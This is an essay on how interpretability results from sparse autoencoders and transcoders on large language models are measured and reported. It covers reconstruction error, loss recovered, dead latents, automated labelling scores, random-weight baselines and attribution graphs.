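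Most of the 2,061 latents did well. Of the 1,347 whose automated interpretability score was at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were fair tests, human raters compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate their latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with about a million.

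Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity. Their figure is six per cent, which is small for "many", and a few of the worst cases may have arisen because the new passages began with the crucial words and so gave the model no context. On the other hand, the filter had already removed four fifths of the sample, probably leaving the simpler latents. The test is also easier to pass than Anthropic's. Tian and colleagues test only close imitations of the passages that activate a latent, whereas a passage about Angkor Wat fits the label "popular tourist attractions" but may look nothing like those passages. Much of the gap between the two results could therefore come from labels that are too broad.

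It's unclear which design choices lower sensitivity. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents stay active when a passage is paraphrased, using small GPT-2 dictionaries that cap the number of latents active at once. Raising the cap from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rarer latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made little difference. By contrast, Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew and rose slightly as more latents were active. The two studies used different models, latents and tests, and both left out the rarest latents, which are much of the reason for building a huge dictionary. A developer therefore can't assume that a sensitivity figure from someone else's model applies to their own.

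### What to disclose about the examples

A developer can answer most of these doubts without revealing anything about its model's weights. It should describe how it found each latent, including any negative prompts it used and whether it ranked latents by activation or by effect. Templeton and colleagues explain their methods well in general but seldom say which one they used to find a particular latent.

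The number of latents inspected matters just as much, though a rough figure would be enough. The Sonnet paper gives no count of the latents inspected to choose its four illustrative features.

Someone else should be able to apply the selection rule. Saying that the latents were chosen for their "straightforward interpretations" is honest, but two people using that rule would choose different latents. A better rule would be to write 20 prompts in advance and show the most active latent on the last token of each, including latents that make no sense.

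Finally, researchers should show examples from the whole range of activation strengths and report the share of activations that each group represents. Anthropic shows random passages from bands of activation strength, which is more than many papers offer, but the bands are equally wide and can contain very different numbers of activations. If 90% of a latent's activations fall in the lowest of ten such bands, and a page shows the same number of passages from each band, only a tenth of the passages will represent that 90%. Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by dividing activations into ten groups of equal size. Printing the percentage beside each band would also work, and would take one extra column.

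## Reconstruction, downstream loss and dead latents

Five statistics describe the dictionary as a whole, whereas the examples in a paper describe single latents. A developer can calculate all five by running a sample of text through the model and the dictionary. Each is an average or a count, and any one can look good when the dictionary is poor.

### Reconstruction error and L0

Normalised reconstruction error compares the dictionary's errors with those of a very lazy substitute, which gives the average activation vector for every token. Variance explained is the same information the other way round:

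$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2} \qquad\qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \text{normalised error}$$

As before, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction of **x**. The average vector is $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, and 𝔼 is the average over all tokens in the sample. An error of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an error of 1 means it is no better than using the average vector.

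Because the formula squares distances, tokens with unusually long activation vectors count for far more than the rest. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, an early open model, the vector for the first token of a text was more than ten times as long as the others. If one token in 64 has a vector ten times as long as the rest, it supplies 100 of every 163 units of squared length, or 61%. A dictionary that copied that token perfectly but explained only 10% of the variance everywhere else would still score about 65%.

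Gao and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every vector to the same length before they measure the error. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all of Sonnet's activations by a single number, which keeps long vectors longer than short ones, so the two teams' figures don't measure quite the same thing. Sonnet's dictionaries are probably less lopsided than the example, since they contain latents for so many London boroughs.

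A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that the model will predict well from the reconstruction. In GPT-2 small, the first token had a low normalised error, but running the model on the reconstruction harmed predictions at that position more than at others. Similarly, the error fell in the last two layers, but the harm to predictions was greater there than in earlier layers.

L0 is the average number of latents active per token:

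$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{number of latents } i \text{ with } f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0\,\right]$$

A small L0 makes activations easier to read, because a person has 50 labels to look at instead of 5,000, but it also makes them harder to reconstruct. L0 and reconstruction error therefore mean little without each other. As the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions in the activation vector, reconstruction becomes trivial. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and when Gao and colleagues allowed 512 active latents per token, many latents were active much of the time and were noticeably harder to interpret.

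A low L0 and low reconstruction error don't prove that a dictionary is useful. A dictionary of unlimited size could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would have an L0 of 1 and no error, but nobody would learn anything from it.

L0 is also partly a design choice. Gao and colleagues set it directly with TopK, a rule that keeps the *k* most active latents and sets the others to zero. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper behind the Claude 3.5 Haiku case studies, describes aiming for an L0 in the low hundreds because this gave interpretable results. The team had to raise the sparsity penalty for larger Haiku transcoders to keep L0 from growing with size.

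### Loss recovered

A language model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better. Researchers minimise a different loss when they train a dictionary, and the scaling charts in the Sonnet paper show only the dictionary's loss.

To find out how much a dictionary's errors matter, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original activations, run the remaining layers and measure the model's loss again. They often report the result as loss recovered:

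$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The ablated loss is the model's loss when researchers remove the activations, for example by setting them to zero. A score of 100% means the reconstruction does not increase the loss, and 0% means it is no better than removing the activations.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.3 when it runs on the reconstruction. If the ablated loss is 12.0, the dictionary recovers 97%. If the ablated loss is 5.0, it recovers 90%:

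$$\frac{12.0-2.3}{12.0-2.0} = 97\% \qquad\qquad \frac{5.0-2.3}{5.0-2.0} = 90\%$$

The dictionary and the damage are the same in both cases, and the first score is higher only because its baseline is worse. A loss of 12.0 is worse than guessing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which would give ln 100,000, or about 11.5, so even a poor reconstruction scores well against it. A developer can choose a milder baseline, such as replacing each activation vector with the average one, but a reader can't interpret the percentage without knowing which baseline the developer used.

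Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline of zeros. They put this figure in a footnote because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that the percentage is hard to take seriously. The main text instead reports that GPT-4 running on the reconstruction had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

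To work out such a figure, a developer needs to know how loss falls as training compute grows, which it can learn by training a series of models of different sizes. It finds the amount of compute *C*′ at which a normally trained model would have the same loss as the model running on the reconstruction, then divides by the compute *C* that it actually used:

$$L(C') = L_{\text{reconstructed}} \qquad\qquad \text{equivalent compute} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

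For the model with losses of 2.0 and 2.3, suppose that loss is proportional to *C* to the power −0.05, so that a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by about 12%. Then the equivalent compute is

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{2.3}{2.0}\right)^{-1/0.05} = 1.15^{-20} \approx 6\%$$

The dictionary that recovers 97% of the loss by one measure and 90% by another raises the model's loss to that of a model trained with about 6% as much compute. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so even a small increase in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute.

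Comparing the downstream loss to that of a model trained with less compute is more informative than reporting a percentage of loss recovered, because it requires no ablation baseline and readers have some idea of how much worse a model trained with a tenth of the compute would be. It also suits closed models, because a developer can publish the compute ratio without revealing either the loss or the compute.

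Outsiders can't check a compute-equivalent figure for downstream loss without the developer's curve of loss against compute. Two models with the same average loss can also make different mistakes. A model trained with less compute is probably somewhat worse at most things, whereas GPT-4 with some activations replaced by a dictionary's reconstructions might be nearly normal on most text and terrible on some of it. Gao and colleagues also measured Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's predicted probabilities before and after the replacement and so detects changes that cancel out in the average loss.

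The 10% figure may also be too high. It comes from a dictionary at a single layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. The team used 64-token passages throughout and found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct. Chatbot conversations usually run much longer.

### Dead latents

The dead share is the fraction of a dictionary's latents that never activate on a large sample of text:

$$\text{dead share} = \frac{\text{number of latents with } f_i(\mathbf{x}) = 0 \text{ on all } N \text{ tokens of the sample}}{\text{number of latents in the dictionary}}$$

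It matters partly because papers advertise the size of their dictionaries, and the number of latents that do anything can be much smaller. The Sonnet and GPT-4 teams both used a threshold of 10 million tokens:

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.03 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
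| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | about 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

Sonnet's largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. It also has twice as many latents as the GPT-4 dictionary, but fewer of them are live.

Training methods probably explain much of the difference. In tests on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions. They prevented most of this by starting each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and by adding a loss term that trained dead latents to predict what the live ones had failed to reconstruct. A dead latent normally gets no training signal because it contributes nothing to the output. The added term provides one, so the latent can become active again.

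A low share of dead latents is therefore a good sign about training, but it is weak evidence that the latents are meaningful. A latent that activates on one token in 10 million counts as live, even if no one can make sense of the tokens it activates on.

A high dead share can mislead in the opposite direction. A latent that responds to something occurring once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of staying inactive throughout a sample of 10 million (*e*^−0.1 ≈ 0.90). The test would count it as dead, although it may be the kind of rare latent that justifies building a huge dictionary. A paper should report the sample size along with the dead share, as both of these papers do.

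### What developers have printed

The table below puts the published figures for three closed models side by side.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dictionary | SAEs | SAE | Cross-layer transcoder |
| What it reconstructs | Residual stream at the middle layer | Residual stream five sixths of the way through | Outputs of the MLP layers |
| Latents | About 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million | 30 million (largest) |
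| Normalised error | At most 35% | Shown on a chart | 21.7%, averaged across layers |
| L0 | Under 300 | Set in advance by TopK | 235 |
| Effect on predictions | No figure in the text or appendices | Equivalent to 10% of pretraining compute; 98.2% of loss recovered against zeros | A figure for a smaller model only |

The Sonnet entries for error and L0 are bounds that cover all three dictionaries. "At least 65%" of variance explained could mean 65% for the smallest dictionary and 80% for the largest, or 66% for all of them, so a reader can't tell how much the extra 33 million latents improved reconstruction. The bounds also describe performance on text that is unsuitable for some purposes, because Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries on text that included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users.

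The more serious omission is downstream loss. The paper gives no number that shows whether Sonnet would still write fluent English if it ran on the reconstruction alone. The steering demonstrations don't show this either, because the researchers added back everything the dictionary had failed to capture.

Haiku's transcoder predicts the output of MLP layers, while Sonnet's dictionaries reconstruct activations, so the transcoder's error of 21.7% doesn't show that it is better. An average across layers can also hide a layer that the transcoder reconstructs badly. The L0 figures aren't comparable either, because a cross-layer transcoder's active latents are spread over many layers.

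Ameisen and colleagues test predictions directly, but their result is easy to misread. Their introduction states that replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoder latents matches its outputs in about 50% of cases. They specify later that this figure is for a small 18-layer research model, not Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had a normalised error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. Haiku's error was nearly twice as large, so there is no reason to assume that its outputs would match as often.

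However, the test was hard. The researchers used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. Replacing every MLP layer is also more demanding than replacing the activations at one point, because errors in early layers feed into later ones.

### What the missing part contains

The GPT-4 result is strong evidence that the model uses at least some of what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Removing that part of the activations raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. An error of 20% or 30% therefore can't be assumed to be harmless, as it would be if the missing part were just noise that the model ignores.

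Some of it may be out of reach of larger dictionaries as well. When Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, the fit was much better if they included a floor that depended only on the number of active latents *k*:

$$\text{floor}(k) = \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

This gives about 20% for *k* = 32 and about 18% for *k* = 128. The formula holds only for small *k*. The team had at first expected no floor, because a large enough dictionary can in principle reconstruct anything. They don't fully understand why one exists, but they hypothesize that activations mix components, some with much less structure than others and some perhaps pure noise. In a separate test on random noise, error fell very slowly as the dictionary grew, roughly as size to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small.

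Templeton and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Wes Gurnee, *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, which reported that an SAE's reconstruction disturbed a model's predictions more than a random change of the same size did. If that holds for a closed model, variance explained overstates the quality of its dictionary.

Part of the error comes from shrinkage. The sparsity penalty used for Sonnet makes latents activate too weakly, which Templeton and colleagues believe significantly harms performance. The dictionary may have the right latents at the wrong strengths. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by keeping the same latents active and adjusting only their strengths. This improved both reconstruction and predictions, but closed only part of the gap between dictionaries trained with the penalty and those trained with TopK.

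Missing concepts are more worrying. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked which had their own latents. Usually only the common ones did. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents for the same chance.

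A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. The Sonnet team point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But they think their dictionaries may need to be orders of magnitude larger to cover all the features in Sonnet, and that finding the rest with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. The problem probably gets worse as models grow, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

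None of the five statistics would show that a rare concept was missing. Suppose a concept appears once in 100 million tokens, and losing it adds 5 to the model's loss each time. The model's predictions would be much worse on those tokens, but its average loss would rise by only 0.00000005. The change in variance explained would also be too small to notice. This is a serious gap for safety research, because the behaviour researchers most want to detect may be very rare.

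Unusual text causes a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part of the computation "dark matter", and they give an example in which it hides everything of interest. Haiku refuses a request for a macro that searches for passwords, even though the request is disguised with scrambled spelling and random capitals. The researchers wanted to trace the refusal back to the words that triggered it, but they couldn't, because almost everything on the scrambled words was reconstruction error. They don't find this surprising, since the prompt is so unlike the text that the transcoder usually handles. A reader who knew only that the average error was 21.7% would have had no reason to expect it.

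## What share of the latents can be interpreted

A dictionary could score well on all five statistics even if it were full of latents that nobody understands. To find out what share can be interpreted, researchers have to draw latents at random, try to label each one, and count the failures. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that explaining the Gemma Scope dictionaries alone would require tens of millions of labels, so researchers usually have a language model do the labeling.

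### How automated scoring works

One of the first versions used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a typical recent version in a set of research notes from 2025:

1. Collect some of the passages that activate the latent most strongly, some from each band of weaker activation, and some on which it is inactive.
2. Have a language model write a label, or explanation, from these passages.
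3. Give a language model this explanation and a new set of passages, with the activations hidden, and ask it to predict how strongly the latent responds to each.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is the correlation between the two.

Researchers now use at least three versions of the last two steps, and the same number means different things in each:

| Method | What the judge has to do | Usual score | Score for guessing |
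|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the latent's activation at every token | Correlation | 0 |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the latent | Accuracy | 0.5, if half of the passages do |
| Fuzzing | Tell passages with the right tokens highlighted from passages with the wrong ones | AUROC | 0.5 |

AUROC is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance for the other two methods, although it is respectable for simulation.

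Several choices can change the score even when the dictionary stays the same, including which language model is used in the evaluation. A weak model may write a bad explanation for a clear latent, and Paulo and Belrose object that such scores make it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the latent. The studies below used Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, so their scores aren't comparable.

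A test that uses only the passages with the strongest activations will make the dictionary look more interpretable than it is, because labels fit strong activations better than weak ones, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent showed. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, avoids this in its detection test by drawing passages from every tenth of the activation distribution and adding twenty random ones on which the latent is inactive. It also warns that simulation favours broad explanations. A judge that predicts activation on every "stop" can get a high correlation even if the latent responds to the word only in certain contexts.

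The passages on which the latent is inactive may matter most, though they are easy to overlook. Suppose a latent responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge and the explanation is "bridges". Few random passages mention any bridge, so the judge will rarely make a wrong prediction because the explanation is too broad. Passages about the Forth Bridge would reveal the problem, because the judge would wrongly predict that the latent is active on them.

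The proportion of inactive passages also matters. Suppose the judge correctly recognises 90% of the passages that activate a latent and wrongly picks 10% of the others. If half of the test passages activate the latent, the accuracy is 90%. In ordinary text, perhaps one passage in a thousand does:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 999} \approx 0.9\%$$

The latent would then be inactive on more than 99% of the passages that fit the label. The score of 0.90 is still useful for comparing latents on the same test, but it doesn't mean that the label is 90% right.

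### The test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues deferred the question of whether most latents are interpretable to a later section, but there they compared latents with neurons instead. They picked 100 latents and 100 MLP neurons at random, had Claude 3 Opus explain each one and predict its activations on held-out text, and concluded that the latents were "significantly more interpretable on average".

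The paper supports this with a histogram of the scores. A second chart, based on the 0–3 rubric, shows that random latents were also more specific than neurons in the preceding layer. The researchers inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. They then checked that the latents weren't just copies of neurons. For 82% of a random subset of latents from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

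Neither this section nor the appendices include the two averages, the scores of individual latents, or the share that Opus failed to explain. Readers can estimate some of this from the histogram, but they have to decide what counts as a failure. The prose also leaves out which dictionary the 100 latents came from and whether the team excluded dead ones. Excluding them would make little difference for the smallest dictionary, but a random 100 latents from the largest would include about 65 dead ones.

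The comparison with neurons could have come out the same way whether 80% of the latents were interpretable or 20%, as long as neurons did worse. So the paper never supports the claim that most latents are interpretable, and to be fair, it never makes it. But the team had almost everything it needed to estimate the share. With 100 latents drawn at random, the margin of error is at most ten percentage points:

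$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.098$$

All the authors had to do was choose a cut-off and count.

### Why the average can mislead

Even a printed average would leave a problem that Smith and colleagues describe. The usual average gives every latent the same weight, although some are active on one token in a million and others on one in three. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each latent is active. If latent *i* has score *s*ᵢ and is active on a fraction *p*ᵢ of tokens, the two averages for a dictionary of *M* latents are

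$$\text{uniform} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i \qquad\qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The *p*ᵢ sum to L0, so the weighted average is roughly the expected score of a latent chosen at random from those active on a random token.

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents. Of these, 9,900 are easy to interpret, with a score of 0.9, but each is active on only one token in 10,000. The other 100 are hard to interpret, with a score of 0.1, and each is active on half of all tokens.

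| | Clean latents | Messy latents | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Active on a typical token | 0.99 | 50 | 50.99 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 uniform, 0.12 weighted |

Ninety-nine per cent of the latents are interpretable, but a reader looking at a typical token will see about 50 meaningless labels and one good one. Smith and colleagues describe a more extreme dictionary, in which most latents respond to specific pairs of tokens and a small remainder does all the reconstruction. This dictionary would get an excellent score if every latent counted equally, but it would explain almost nothing.

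The DeepMind team trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and found that latents active more often tended to score lower. Uniform averages showed no clear pattern across designs, but weighted averages showed that nearly all the dictionaries became less interpretable as L0 rose.

A random sample of 100 latents can easily miss the ones that are active most often. Sonnet's dictionaries had an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token (L0), so the activation frequencies in each dictionary add up to less than 300. Fewer than 3,000 latents can therefore be active on a tenth of tokens or more, which is under 0.3% of even the smallest dictionary. A random sample of 100 has at least a 75% chance of containing none of them, even though they could make up most of the latents active on a given token.

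A latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour contributes almost nothing to the weighted average, so a safety researcher may care more about the uniform average. Smith and colleagues also aren't sure that frequent latents are defective, since they may represent something that nobody yet knows how to interpret. When the team changed the sparsity penalty to suppress these latents, the weighted scores tended to improve, but the researchers acknowledge that the new penalty may only have split each one into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. Once the latents have been scored, reporting both averages takes almost no extra work.

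### Scores on a model that has learned nothing

A score of 0.8 means little until someone has measured what the method scores where there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured this null baseline on Pythia, a family of open models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

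- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred

The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE, had Llama-3.1-70B write explanations for them, and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlap, while the control is near chance. Variance explained was also broadly similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered can't be tested this way, because a random model predicts very poorly with or without an SAE.

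Even a network with random weights can have interpretable latents, because it treats the same token in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a direction for the word "Tuesday", and a judge can correctly label it "the word Tuesday", but that label describes the text rather than anything the model has learned. In the control, the representation of "Tuesday" changes each time the word appears, and the scores fall sharply.

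Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained models from random ones. For each latent, they took its strongest passages, worked out what fraction *q*ₜ of the total activation fell on each distinct token *t*, and computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \ln q_t$$

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 20 different tokens has an entropy of about 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, entropy stayed lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

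Heap and colleagues also discuss published evidence against their finding. In an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model, automated scores separated the trained version from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, though they report that the gap narrowed as model size increased. Another group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that language is unusual because its meaningful concepts tend to be rare, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a fork, needn't be rare. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

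This result doesn't show that Sonnet's latents are illusory. Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to both the Chinese and English names of the bridge, and a random network has no way of giving the two names the same direction. But that latent was hand-picked. To learn how many of the hundred randomly chosen latents were more than word detectors, a reader would need their entropies or the scores from a randomised copy of Sonnet, whereas the published comparison was only with neurons.

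### Scores for a dictionary that has barely learned

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary and left the model unchanged. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent activates.

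To score interpretability, they drew 200 live latents from each dictionary. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of its top passages, then sorted 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, and a dash means the main text gives no figure.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
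| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability (accuracy) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent (accuracy) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The first row is for JumpReLU dictionaries and the others for BatchTopK, two designs that differ in how they keep most latents inactive. L0 also varies between rows.)

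According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), concept detection (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). This overstates the result, because the closest match comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which has plenty of room to learn and is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction that training moves it toward. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

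Its encoder also trains freely. The encoder determines which passages activate a latent, and an interpretability score depends on nothing else about the dictionary. The frozen encoder is therefore the fair null baseline for that score. The metric does seem to distinguish it from a trained encoder, since only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, when guessing would give 0.5. Still, a developer who announced that a third of its latents scored above 0.7 on this test would be reporting roughly what random weights can achieve.

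The other tests discriminate less well. One checks whether a single latent can detect a concept, such as positive reviews, by searching the whole dictionary for the latent that tracks it best. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with a realistic mixture of common and rare ones, and trained four SAE designs to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common, and the fourth found 43%. The test leaves out the complicated ways features occur together in real models, which the researchers expect would only make recovery harder. The interpretability scores come from a single training run. The researchers describe their results as a critique of current evaluation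 methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

### Whether interpretable dictionaries steer better

A developer might answer that interpretability scores matter only as a means to controlling the model. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested how closely interpretability and control are related. They trained 90 SAEs on three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE an interpretability score and a steering score. To measure steering, they amplified a latent while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the latent's concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings.

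The two scores agreed only weakly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score in any pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and not statistically detectable in those with many active latents.

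Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only latents whose amplification strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved a lot, with the average score on Gemma-2-2B rising from 0.133 to 0.328, but τ fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability stops predicting steering among the latents that steer best. The evidence for this second result is weaker because the two confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which adds noise to the ranking.

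The study ranks whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show that a clearly labelled latent is a poor choice for steering. But it does mean a developer can't use a good interpretability score as evidence of control, or a few good steering examples as evidence that the dictionary is interpretable. Running both tests on the same random sample of latents would show whether a given model's interpretable latents are also good for steering.

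### What a developer should release

The most useful thing to publish is every score for a random sample of live latents, along with each latent's activation frequency. The list would be only a few hundred pairs of numbers, and readers could use it to calculate both averages and apply any cut-off they like.

Papers need to report dead latents separately. If 70% of the live latents in Sonnet's largest dictionary were interpretable, that would be only about 25% of all 34 million latents, most of which are dead. Both figures are legitimate, but readers need to know which one a paper is using.

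The developer should also name the model that wrote the explanations and the one that judged them, publish the prompts, and describe how it chose the test passages, especially the inactive ones. Finally, it should run the same test on a frozen-encoder dictionary or a randomised copy of the model. This requires another training run, but a smaller dictionary is enough if the developer also reports scores for a normally trained one of the same size.

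With invented numbers, the result might read: "Of 200 live latents drawn at random, 118 scored above 0.7, compared with 60 of 200 from a dictionary with a frozen encoder." Those shares are 59% and 30%, each with a margin of error of about seven points.

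## How often circuit tracing fails

Even if every latent in a dictionary had a reliable label, researchers would still have to work out how the latents combine to produce an answer. Circuit tracing attempts this for one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that, by their estimate, it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts they tried, how they chose them and what they counted as satisfying.

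### How researchers build an attribution graph

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have inferred that Dallas is in Texas, or it may have memorised a similar sentence. To find out which, Lindsey's team built an attribution graph using the method from a companion paper by Ameisen and colleagues.

Circuit tracing starts from a replacement model, in which transcoder latents stand in for the MLP layers. The replacement model's errors compound from layer to layer, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the original MLP's output at each layer and token. They also copy and freeze the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt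 by construction. Even a useless transcoder would produce this match, because the error nodes would supply everything it missed.

Freezing attention, along with some scaling factors, makes the direct effect of one latent on another a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of the source latent *s*, and *w* is the strength of its connection to the target *t*. The input to each latent is the sum of its incoming edges, so researchers can trace it back step by step. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them.

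Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. By default they keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output and remove the rest, about nine nodes in ten. They call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep graphs readable.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes. The researchers read text examples for each latent, label it, and group latents with similar roles into supernodes. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, which combine with "capital" latents to promote "Austin". The "Dallas" latents also promote "Austin" directly.

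All of this describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents, and Haiku named other state capitals. Swapping the "Texas" latents for "California" ones made it answer "Sacramento".

| Step | How it can fail | What the researchers choose |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the MLP layers | The dictionary has no latent for a concept, so an error node carries it | The size and sparsity of the dictionary |
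| Freeze attention | The graph can't explain why the model drew on one token and not another | The output token to explain |
| Prune | Influences that are weak one by one but matter together may disappear | The thresholds |
| Label and group | A label is wrong or too coarse | The labels, the groups and the latents to leave out |
| Intervene | The real model doesn't respond as the graph predicts | The strength and the layers |

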